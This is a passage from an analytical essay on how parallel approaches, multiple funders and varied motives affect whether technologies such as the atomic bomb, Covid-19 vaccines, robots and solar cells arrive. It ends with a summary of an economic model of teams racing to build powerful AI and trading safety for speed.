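Los Alamos had to turn the material into a weapon. In the gun design, ordinary explosive fires one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it, which works only if the pressure is almost perfectly symmetrical. Since engineers already understood guns, most of the early work went into a plutonium gun, and a small group studied implosion in case the gun failed.

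In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so in a gun-type bomb the reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, Oppenheimer and Groves accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. The project had too little uranium for the gun design and no working design for its plutonium. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and on 16 July 1945 the team tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert.

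The small implosion group cost little and gave the project about a year's head start on the design it turned out to need. This fits Nelson's advice to run several approaches while each is still cheap.

Lenfle credits the project's success to its pursuit of both designs. That is clearly true of the plutonium bomb. But the uranium bomb, which used the gun design, was ready within weeks of the plutonium bomb, so a project that had chosen either material from the start might still have had a bomb by August 1945. In hindsight, backing both materials may have saved little time. Its value was as insurance against failure, and we can't tell from one successful project how likely failure was.

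The routes also shared an uncertainty about how much material each bomb would need. In October 1942 scientists told Groves that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the true amount had been at the top of that range, every route would probably have been too late for the war, and adding a sixth would not have helped.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up vaccines against Covid-19. Its managers chose several vaccine technologies, then looked for about two candidates in each. A candidate needed promising early data, a realistic chance of starting large trials within months, and a manufacturing process that could produce 100 million doses by mid-2021.

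*COVID-19 Vaccine in Pregnant and Lactating Women* lists six leading vaccine candidates of three types. An mRNA vaccine gives cells instructions for making a viral protein. A viral vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself.

| Type | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | US authorisation in December 2020 |
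| mRNA | Moderna | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Janssen | US authorisation in February 2021, restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | UK authorisation in December 2020, never authorised in the US |
| Protein | Novavax | US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | European approval in November 2022, never authorised in the US |

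Warp Speed also supported a Merck vaccine based on a live virus. Merck dropped it in January 2021 because it produced a weaker immune response than infection did. Pfizer accepted a large advance order but no American government money for development, so its success was not entirely due to the programme.

The planners also overlapped stages that companies normally complete in order, paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Vaccination is the most effective and best way to avoid the disease* notes that the planners expected some candidates to prove ineffective or dangerous and accepted a higher cost to get a vaccine some months sooner.

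mRNA vaccines were the least proven of the three types, but they were authorised first. *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* notes that nobody had ever licensed an RNA vaccine for people. Protein vaccines had the longest record, but a funder who backed only those would have waited until July 2022 for an American authorisation, 19 months after the first mRNA vaccine. Problems with manufacturing and dosage delayed the protein vaccines more than the technology itself did. Novavax reported about 90% protection in June 2021 and then struggled with manufacturing, while Sanofi and GSK lost months because their first version contained too little of the protein.

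Two groups using the same technology could also get different results. CureVac, a German company outside Warp Speed, developed a third mRNA vaccine that was about 48% effective in 2021, compared with about 95% for the first two. Funding a second mRNA candidate therefore helped protect the programme in case the first one failed.

All six leading candidates targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* explains that most developers chose their targets based on previous knowledge. *Development of Corona-virus-disease-19 Vaccines* notes that research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases, had suggested that antibodies against the spike could prevent infection. Pfizer, Moderna, Janssen and Novavax even made the same small change to the protein, to hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Researchers had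 worked out this change on the MERS virus.

This earlier research saved a lot of time. Moderna and its government partners fixed the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, and *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the first volunteer received it 63 days later. Warp Speed had a vaccine on time but missed its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021, since the country had distributed only about 50 million by the end of that month.

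### Alzheimer's drugs

Sharing a target is harmless if the target is right. Suppose six drugs each have an independent 50% chance of working if their common target is right, and no chance if it is wrong. If the target has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one drug works is 94%. If the target has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one drug works falls to just under 30%.

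Most attempts to slow Alzheimer's disease have relied on the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that protein fragments called amyloid build up into plaques in the brain and start the damage. Good evidence supported this idea. Mutations that increase production of harmful amyloid cause a rare inherited form of the disease, and people with Down's syndrome, who carry an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, usually develop plaques by middle age.

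Some companies tried to block the enzymes that cut amyloid fragments loose, and others made antibodies to remove the fragments. In 2010 Eli Lilly stopped trials of an enzyme blocker, semagacestat, because patients who took it got worse. Between 2017 and 2019, companies ended late-stage trials of five drugs that blocked another of the enzymes, and several of these drugs also slightly worsened patients' thinking. Antibodies from Lilly, from Roche, and from Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson also failed in large trials.

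Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues counted 244 Alzheimer's drugs of all kinds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one, which eases symptoms, so the failure rate was 99.6%. As in the earlier example of ten groups on one approach, anyone who revised amyloid's odds after each failure would have nearly given up on it by 2019.

The approach then produced a modest success. In 2022 Eisai and Biogen reported a trial of the antibody lecanemab in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Over 18 months, those given it declined 27% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. The US regulator gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar antibody, donanemab, in 2024. It had approved a third, aducanumab, in 2021 despite conflicting trial results and its own advisers' objections, and Biogen abandoned that drug in 2024.

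Some earlier failures had causes other than a wrong hypothesis. Several of the failed antibodies removed little plaque. In Lilly's first large antibody trials, about a quarter of the patients with mild disease who had brain scans had no amyloid build-up, so the drug could hardly have helped them. Many groups had made the same mistake about whom to treat, which later groups could fix by scanning people before enrolling them. A forecaster who counted every failure as evidence against the amyloid hypothesis would have been too pessimistic.

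Whether companies have reached a treatment for Alzheimer's depends on the standard. Lecanemab and donanemab slow the disease measurably, but as of 2026 no approved drug stops it. Critics doubt that patients would notice the benefit. About one in eight people who took lecanemab in its main trial had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

The amyloid hypothesis may also have crowded out better ideas. In 2019 researchers who favoured other explanations told the journalist Sharon Begley that its supporters had made it hard for them to get funding or publish. Their accounts can't show that the other ideas would have worked. By 2025 the field was more varied, with trials of 138 drugs addressing 15 disease processes. Variety hasn't brought quick success either. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that its diabetes drug semaglutide had failed to slow Alzheimer's disease in two trials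 with about 3,800 participants.

### HIV vaccines

HIV researchers differed more in their methods. They designed some vaccines to produce antibodies, others to train the immune cells that kill infected cells, and several to do both. The table lists the main large trials.

| Result | Trial | Vaccine | Volunteers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | VAX003 and VAX004 | Protein from the surface of HIV | about 7,900 | No protection |
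| 2007 | STEP | Cold virus carrying genes for internal HIV proteins | 3,000 | No protection, and more infections among some vaccinated men |
| 2009 | RV144 | Canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, plus surface protein | 16,402 | 31% fewer infections |
| 2013 | HVTN 505 | DNA, then a cold virus carrying HIV genes | 2,504 | No protection |
| 2020 | HVTN 702 | RV144's combination, adapted for southern Africa | 5,404 | No protection |
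| 2021 | Imbokodo | Different cold virus with genes based on many HIV strains, plus surface protein | 2,600 | No significant protection |
| 2023 | Mosaico | Similar to Imbokodo | 3,900 | No protection |

RV144, an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand, combined approaches in the way Lenfle recommends. One of the vaccine's two components, a version of the virus's surface protein, had already failed by itself. There were 51 infections among vaccinated volunteers and 74 among the rest. The difference may have been luck, as a lone positive result among several trials often is. An adapted version of the vaccine failed in South Africa, which makes luck more plausible, although the strains of HIV there were different and infection rates were higher.

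The vaccines carried HIV proteins or genes into the body in different ways, but none reliably produced antibodies that work against many strains. A useful vaccine probably has to do this because HIV mutates so quickly. In trials published in 2021, more than 4,600 people received infusions of one such antibody or a placebo. The antibody did not significantly reduce infections overall, but it was about 75% effective against strains that were sensitive to it. This suggests that antibodies can protect people if they cover enough strains.

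No HIV vaccine has been licensed as of 2026. Researchers are trying to use a series of different injections to guide the immune system towards making antibodies that work against many strains of the virus. In an early trial of the first step, 35 of 36 vaccinated people produced the desired kind of immune cell, but nobody has shown that the whole series prevents infection. Two groups with different ideas, at Duke University and Scripps Research, had led much of this work, but both depended on the US National Institutes of Health, which decided in May 2025 not to renew its support.

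Meanwhile, drug developers have found another way to prevent HIV infection, a twice-yearly injection of lenacapavir. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 women who received it became infected, and the US regulator approved it for prevention in 2025. A forecast about long-lasting protection from HIV would therefore have had a different outcome from one about HIV vaccines.

### When a large push can work

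In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell when a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be able to achieve artificial general intelligence. They argue that money speeds up a technology only if the problem has enough "surface area", meaning that many people can work on separate parts of it at once. They suggest that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to work on.

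They propose six signs that a field is ready:

- Researchers have divided the goal into known sub-problems.
- They can estimate how much progress more money or equipment will bring.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- There are several ways around each likely bottleneck.
- Tests give quick answers.
- Well-informed companies and governments begin to act as if success were close.

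The Covid-19 vaccines met nearly all of these conditions. Developers had a target and several ways to deliver it, and money could buy factories. Testing was quick because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer's main trial began in July 2020 and had a clear result in November.

The Manhattan Project fits the six signs less well than its reputation suggests. By late 1942 its scientists had identified the main sub-problems and several routes, and most of the eventual spending went on factories. But they could not say how much material a bomb needed, and DuPont thought there was little chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945. Someone applying the six signs strictly might have decided to wait.

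HIV researchers did not know how to make a vaccine produce broad antibodies. More money could pay for larger trials but could not directly supply that knowledge. Testing was also slow. The RV144 trial took six years from its first volunteers to its result, so researchers designed each new vaccine long before they had results from the previous one. Alzheimer's trials often treat each patient for 18 months and take years in total, and researchers running the early ones had no reliable way to check whether a drug was removing amyloid.

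These judgements are much easier in hindsight. In 1984, after scientists had identified the virus that causes AIDS, the US health secretary Margaret Heckler said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Twenty years later, Alzheimer's researchers had a target and several ways to attack it, and large companies were spending heavily, so several of the six signs seemed present. The signs may explain past results better than they predict new ones, and Levin and Maas call them rough.

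### The programmes people remember

Levin and Maas think a large engineering effort will probably achieve artificial general intelligence eventually, partly because such efforts worked for the "most comparable precedents". They list five, all of which succeeded: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings, the Human Genome Project, a gravitational-wave observatory and a particle accelerator. They leave out ITER, a still unfinished international fusion reactor, although their budget comparison includes it and it cost more per year than the last three projects on the list. They mention another counterexample in a footnote. From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Department spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence after wrongly judging that the science was ready.

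Other large programmes are missing too. When President Nixon asked for a campaign against cancer in 1971, he cited the atomic bomb and the moon landing as models, but cancer is still a leading cause of death. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It backed two engine designs in parallel, but both needed heavy shielding to protect the crew from radiation. Long-range missiles also removed much of the military motive for the bomber, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme.

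Forgetting failures can greatly inflate estimates of how often crash programmes succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 programmes succeed, and people remember all the successes but only one in ten of the failures. They will remember 20 successes and 8 failures, and estimate a success rate of 71% instead of 20%.

Even a complete list would not show how much a crash programme improves the chance of success, because governments tend to start one when experts tell them that success is possible. The atomic bomb followed the discovery of fission, and the Covid-19 vaccines followed years of work on related viruses and on mRNA. To separate the effect of the programme from the effect of good timing, historians would need to compare programmes that began with equally strong science but funded different numbers of approaches, and they seldom find such pairs.

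## Robotics and other technologies with many motives

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed each had one main funder and one purpose, but nuclear laboratories, factories, armies and ministries have all paid for robots since the 1940s, often with little interest in what the others wanted.

### Who has paid for robots

Factories have long been the largest buyers of robots. In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a machine. It saved wages and spared workers a dangerous job. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and now use 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) puts the market for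 new installations at a record $16.7 billion.

Keeping people out of danger has also been a motive by itself. From the late 1940s, the US Atomic Energy Commission funded remote-controlled arms for handling radioactive material. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the plant's operator sent in robots that the American company iRobot had developed for soldiers. *2.2万台出货，不足10天开机*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that one Chinese firm's four-legged robots now work at more than 100 electrical substations.

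Defence money paid for much of the early work on legged robots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Boston Dynamics to build a four-legged robot that could carry soldiers' equipment, but the US Marine Corps shelved it in 2015 because it was too noisy. Google owned Boston Dynamics by then. The carmaker Hyundai bought control of the company in 2021 and wants to use its humanoid robots in car factories. Work on walking machines continued after the Marine Corps lost interest because other companies saw a use for them.

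Governments also support robotics to strengthen national industry. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes China's plan for 2026 to 2030, which puts robots at the centre of its industrial system. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the IFR's president credits China's success to a national strategy that began ten years ago. This claim is hard to check because Chinese factories had other reasons to automate. Makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 72% of the robots added in China in 2025.

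### Ageing and factory robots

The best evidence that a motive increased the use of robots concerns labour shortages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, asked whether countries with ageing workforces automate more. In their model, younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories. When such workers become scarce, their wages rise, and a firm replaces them with machines once

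W / A > P,

where W is the wage, A is a worker's output relative to a machine's, and P is the cost of the machine. Suppose a machine costs $20 an hour and a worker who produces the same amount costs $18. The firm keeps the worker. If a shortage raises the wage by 15%, to $20.70, the firm buys the machine.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries' ageing with their growth in robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the increase in the ratio of workers above 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Countries where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. They estimate that the gap in robot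 adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had aged like Germany.

Automation might change the age of a workforce, for example by attracting or discouraging young migrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates, which later robots can't have affected, and got very similar results. They also checked whether ageing countries buy more equipment of every kind. These countries bought more automatic welding machines and other automatic tools, but not more computers or hand-operated machine tools.

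This is good evidence about adoption, although countries with low birth rates may differ in ways that nobody measured. It is weaker evidence about whether a new technology will be reached, because most of these firms were buying robots that already worked. Ageing countries also patented and exported more automation technology, which is more relevant to that question. One country's labour shortage can therefore help pay for a technology that other countries use too.

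A sudden shortage of workers had a similar effect on American farms. Michael Clemens and colleagues found that after the US government excluded the Mexican farm labourers known as braceros in the 1960s, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise.

### Care robots in Japan

An ageing population needs more care as well as more factory workers, which gives a second motive for developing robots, but care robots have so far disappointed. By 2018 Japan's government had spent well over $300 million on developing them, according to the anthropologist James Wright. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% had introduced one. In the nursing home where Wright did fieldwork, the robots tended to create more work for the staff. Staff soon stopped using a robot for lifting residents, because wheeling it from room to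 room took too much time.

Simpler devices have done better. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used a 2017 survey to study Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots, many of which only monitored residents, had less trouble keeping staff. These homes also employed more care workers, so the robots were helping carers rather than replacing them.

Japan needed carers, but a need attracts investment in a technology only if somebody can afford a machine that meets it. Care homes depend largely on fees set by a public insurance system, and lifting a frail person safely is much harder than lifting a metal casting. Subsidies could persuade homes to buy robots but could not make staff use them. A forecaster in 2010 who treated ageing as a single strong motive would have been right about factory robots but too optimistic about care robots.

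Companies are now trying to sell robots directly to families as companions. 千龙网's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026), a Chinese article that reads partly like company promotion, reports that the Chinese firm UBTech has received 13,361 orders for a companion robot. UBTech expects to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 in 2026, so it is too early to know whether owners will keep using the robots.

### How Europe made the case for robots

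In 2005 European companies and research institutes founded a robotics platform called EUROP with support from the European Commission. *Mind the gaps! EU and the makings of robot autonomy*, by Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, examines how EUROP's members and their academic partners justified their plans. At the launch, the commissioner Viviane Reding said robotics would help Europe meet its need for more growth, jobs and security, and deal with its ageing population.

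One way to tell whether a motive drove spending on robotics or was only used to promote it is to ask who would have paid less without it. The evidence is clearest for growth. EUROP said openly in its 2009 research agenda that industry would be the main driver, because it had the greatest need for innovation and a strong position in the world market. There is partial evidence for ageing and security, since the European Union funded separate robotics projects on each. The evidence looks weakest for jobs. Robots may create jobs by making a company more competitive, but it is hard to identify anyone who bought or funded a robot for that reason.

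This sorting is tentative, because Rommetveit and colleagues analysed documents and did not trace budgets. They do give a reason to doubt that social needs shaped the research. EUROP wrote in its agenda that ethical, legal and social issues should not become barriers, but it largely took people's needs for granted and included little about how to find out what they wanted from robots.

University researchers made a separate bid for money through a consortium called Robot Companions for Citizens, which had 73 partners and proposed machines that could feel and respond to people. Its manifesto cited an ageing population, disasters, the economic downturn, trade imbalances and industrial decline. Rommetveit and colleagues, who had dealt with the consortium directly, thought its members mainly shared a fascination with building things that move, think and feel. Such curiosity keeps many researchers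 working for modest pay, but a large laboratory also needs funding.

The consortium was one of six finalists for a very large European research grant, but lost to two others. The researchers had cited five public problems to justify the plan, but they made all five arguments to the same funder, so one decision was enough to defeat it. They had also barely consulted the companies that might have paid for it instead.

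### Industrial robots in 2026

The table gives the federation's figures for some of the largest markets.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

Robot installations fell by 11% in the European Union (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*) but grew in the United States and India. This variety is only partly reassuring, because the world total depends heavily on China. China's increase of almost 60,000 robots was about as large as the increase for the whole world, so installations elsewhere hardly changed in total. A 30% fall in China's installations would remove about 106,000 robots a year, more than the United States, Japan and Germany install together.

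In 2009, the financial crisis hit nearly every robot market, and worldwide installations fell by almost half. Factories have separate motives for buying robots, such as saving wages, replacing missing workers and avoiding injuries, but they pay for the robots from the same investment budget, which shrinks in a recession. Installations roughly doubled the following year, so the crisis delayed purchases but did not end the industry.

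Sales outside factories give the robotics industry some protection. IFR's *Press Releases* put worldwide shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%. About 117,000 of these robots move goods, for example in warehouses, and demand for them may hold up when factories stop investing.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage, and even the number sold is uncertain. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a worldwide total of about 19,100 for the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree made three quarters of the 2026 total. Another estimate is about 22,000, and a Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may differ because some include machines that others leave out.

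The buyers' motives matter more than the number of robots shipped. 金融界's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告，2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量超2.2万台* (2026) summarises a Chinese state research academy's study of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data. Another 19% guided visitors or shoppers, while only about 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, which is compatible with the study's figures only if "commercial" includes shows and shop guides.

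Such buyers bring in money, but not all of them need a robot that can do useful work. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has suggested that for large-scale use, a robot should complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, following spoken or written instructions. A robot can make money dancing on stage without getting closer to that standard. According to the DoNews column, a considerable share of humanoids operate fewer than ten days a month, and the price of hiring one for a performance has fallen by 80% to 90%. A university that buys two for research may not need more for years, while a factory that finds two worthwhile might order twenty.

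China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots in 2025, with over 330 models but far fewer approaches. The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* calls the Chinese sector "rife with copycats". Most developers train neural networks to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Like the makers of home robots, they differ over whether to use legs or wheels and where to get training data, which can also come from simulations. Some now start from a general AI model made by another company, such as Alibaba.

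Many of these companies depend on the same investors. Chinese firms working on robots and other AI with a physical body raised about 93.5 billion yuan (more than $13 billion) in the first half of 2026, roughly six times as much as a year earlier if the reported fivefold increase is on top of the original amount. They raised 31.3 billion yuan in August but only 4.9 billion in the first half of October. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the October figure covers only half a month, including a week-long national holiday.

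Raising money on the stock market has also become harder. Unitree's shares lost more than half of their peak value within a month of its listing in August (Tan, 2026, *China’s robot boom hits an unexpected speed bump*). Regulators then slowed other listings. *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports their concern that revenue from state-backed projects may not reflect real demand. If so, industrial policy is creating some of the sales that attract private investors, and state and private funding could fall together. Robot companies have also invested in one another, with 29 Chinese firms making more than 100 such outside investments, so one firm's losses can spread to others.

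One downturn could therefore bankrupt many humanoid makers. The research academy expects a first shakeout within two to three years, and some firms have already failed. One of them, Yinghe Robotics, once valued at $500 million, sold to five markets: emergency services, city management, warehouses, health care and factories. It earned only 4.33 million yuan in 2025, mostly from demonstrations and showcase projects. Having five motives for buying robots did not save the company, because none of them produced regular customers.

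The technology would probably suffer less than the companies. If most of the failures are copycats, the surviving firms could still pursue nearly all the approaches. Suppliers of gears and joints are selling more to robot makers, and their factories could serve the ones that survive. Some large manufacturers are becoming their own customers. Foxconn, which assembles electronics, plans to put more than 50,000 robots in its own factories. It doesn't need to convince stock market investors that somebody will buy them, although it would probably slow down if demand for electronics collapsed.

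### Solar cells

People also had many motives for buying solar cells, and one group of buyers often made the technology cheap enough for the next. Gregory Nemet traces this history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon cell in 1954, but it was far too expensive for ordinary electricity. The American space programme bought solar cells anyway because satellites needed a light power source that lasted for years. In the 1970s, oil companies and coastguards bought cheaper panels for offshore platforms and buoys, where they would otherwise have had to keep replacing batteries.

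After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government bought solar panels to help manufacturers improve them, but it cut its support sharply in the 1980s. Japan, which had little oil, kept supporting the technology. Its electronics companies put small solar cells in calculators, and in 1994 the government began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale. Germany's motives included climate protection and opposition to nuclear power. From 2000 it guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies built huge factories to supply that market, and when European demand weakened, China's government subsidised installations at home.

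Our World in Data puts the price of solar panels at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Each doubling of total production cut the price by about 20%, so the price halved after about three doublings. Germany could afford to subsidise rooftop panels partly because earlier buyers had paid for many of those doublings.

These motives depended on one another, so the calculation for motives that can each support the work alone doesn't apply. Suppose a technology needs four kinds of buyer, one after another, and each appears in time with probability 0.7. The chance that all four appear is 0.7^4, or 24%. If either of two countries could independently supply each kind of buyer, the chance of getting each kind would rise to 91%, and the chance of getting all four to 69%. Solar power had this kind of backup in the 1980s, when Japan kept going after the United States cut back.

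Humanoid robots may be in a similar position. Laboratories and entertainers are buying them now, and makers hope these sales will lower the price enough for factories and then for families. This works only if the early sales improve what later buyers need. Solar cells for satellites had to be efficient and reliable, which also made them useful on roofs. Performing on stage improves a robot's balance, but it doesn't necessarily improve the hand skills that factories and families need.

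### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. By any ordinary standard, the technology for supersonic airliners was therefore reached, but airlines stopped using it.

The British and French governments backed Concorde because they wanted prestige and a strong aircraft industry. Their treaty had no exit clause, which helped the project survive when a new British government wanted to leave in 1964. Passengers wanted to save time. Airlines needed enough passengers to cover the cost of fuel, which depended on flying many routes. People under the flight path objected to the sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Most airlines with options to buy Concorde gave them up, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service. The US Congress had already stopped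 funding Boeing's rival design in 1971, partly because of its cost and noise.

Public opposition reduced the number of available routes, which weakened the commercial motive, and higher oil prices weakened it further. Prestige was enough reason for countries to fund the first aircraft but not a successor, because a country gains less prestige from doing something a second time.

No supersonic airliner carries passengers in 2026, but the motives for building one have changed again. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft that year and plans a full-size airliner. In December 2025 it also announced a sale of gas turbines, based on its aircraft engine, to a company that builds data centres. Boom said the income would help pay for the airliner, so demand for electricity could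 help fund supersonic flight.

### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many people expected somebody to clone a human soon afterwards. As of 2026, nobody has shown credible evidence of having done so. A company linked to a religious movement claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never allowed independent tests.

Infertile couples might want to use human cloning to have a genetically related child, and some bereaved parents might want a copy of a child who had died. But these motives attracted little money, because few people wanted a clone and most infertile couples had other options, such as IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Dozens of countries also banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning.

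Cloning a human would also have been dangerous. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported that they had cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly. They had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. At that rate, one human birth would take about ten surrogates.

Medical research might also have improved cloning, since cloned human embryos could provide stem cells that match a patient. But in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned ordinary mouse cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells without using an embryo, and researchers did the same with human cells a year later. This gave scientists an easier way to pursue much of the medical goal, so the medical motive, though still strong, did less to advance cloning.

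### Technologies that people have resisted

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that seemed to offer large benefits but that people avoided or held back. Katja Grace, who co-founded the group, listed candidates in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including human cloning, genetic changes to babies, geoengineering, nuclear power and a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium that can cause deadly disease. American regulators blocked human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

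These cases count against Bostrom's 2002 claim that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed some types of nuclear technology without banning them, by making development so expensive that companies left many designs unexplored.

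Nielsen answers the possible objection that those designs no longer had much commercial potential by arguing that public feeling and other outside pressures can change a technology's commercial potential. If a technology loses its "commercial potential" whenever opposition succeeds, Bostrom's claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. Testing the claim would require estimating the potential before the opposition began.

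The list can't show how often resistance works, because Grace was looking for technologies that people had held back, so those that went ahead despite strong opposition are missing. Religious leaders and some scientists condemned IVF in the 1970s, for example, but many patients wanted it and it is now routine. Some technologies on the list may also have been less useful than they seemed, in which case people gave up little by avoiding them.

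### Counting motives before the outcome is known

Successful technologies pose the opposite problem, because success creates motives. Cheap solar panels attracted buyers who had no interest in them at $106 per watt. Suppose 100 technologies each start with one motive, and 30 succeed for purely technical reasons. Each of the 30 then attracts three more kinds of buyer, each with a new motive. A historian who counted motives at the end would find that every technology with four motives had succeeded and every technology with one had failed, even though the number of motives had no effect on success.

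A fair comparison would start from a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright asked experts to judge the list in 2002, they thought fewer than half had arrived on time. A historian could count the kinds of funder each item had in 1967 and check whether items with more kinds arrived on time more often.

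Even that comparison could mislead, because promising technologies attract more funders from the start. A stronger test would use something that adds or removes a motive without making the technology easier or harder to build. The past birth rates that Acemoglu and Restrepo used come close for labour shortages. A change to a ban on overland supersonic flight might also work, if politics were the only reason for the change.

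## How the number of competitors affects speed and safety

More efforts, approaches and motives make a technology more likely to arrive, and usually make it arrive sooner. Whether that is good depends on what the technology does. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn dismisses that precision as "pure fantasy", because the physicists could have been using the wrong model. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb did use a wrong model, and the bomb released two and a half times as much energy as they had calculated.

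*Conditional risk* is the chance of disaster given that the technology is reached. The overall chance of disaster is the conditional risk multiplied by the chance that somebody reaches the technology. Extra competitors can raise the chance that somebody reaches it. They can also raise the conditional risk, because rivals in a hurry may take fewer precautions.

### Skill and risk-taking decide the winner

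*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

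A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means teams differ a lot in skill, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win taken from a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

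s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the conditional risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to consider only the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by Δ in capability, it can overtake a leader with safety s only by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ. It prefers to lose, which is worth (1 − e)s, as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

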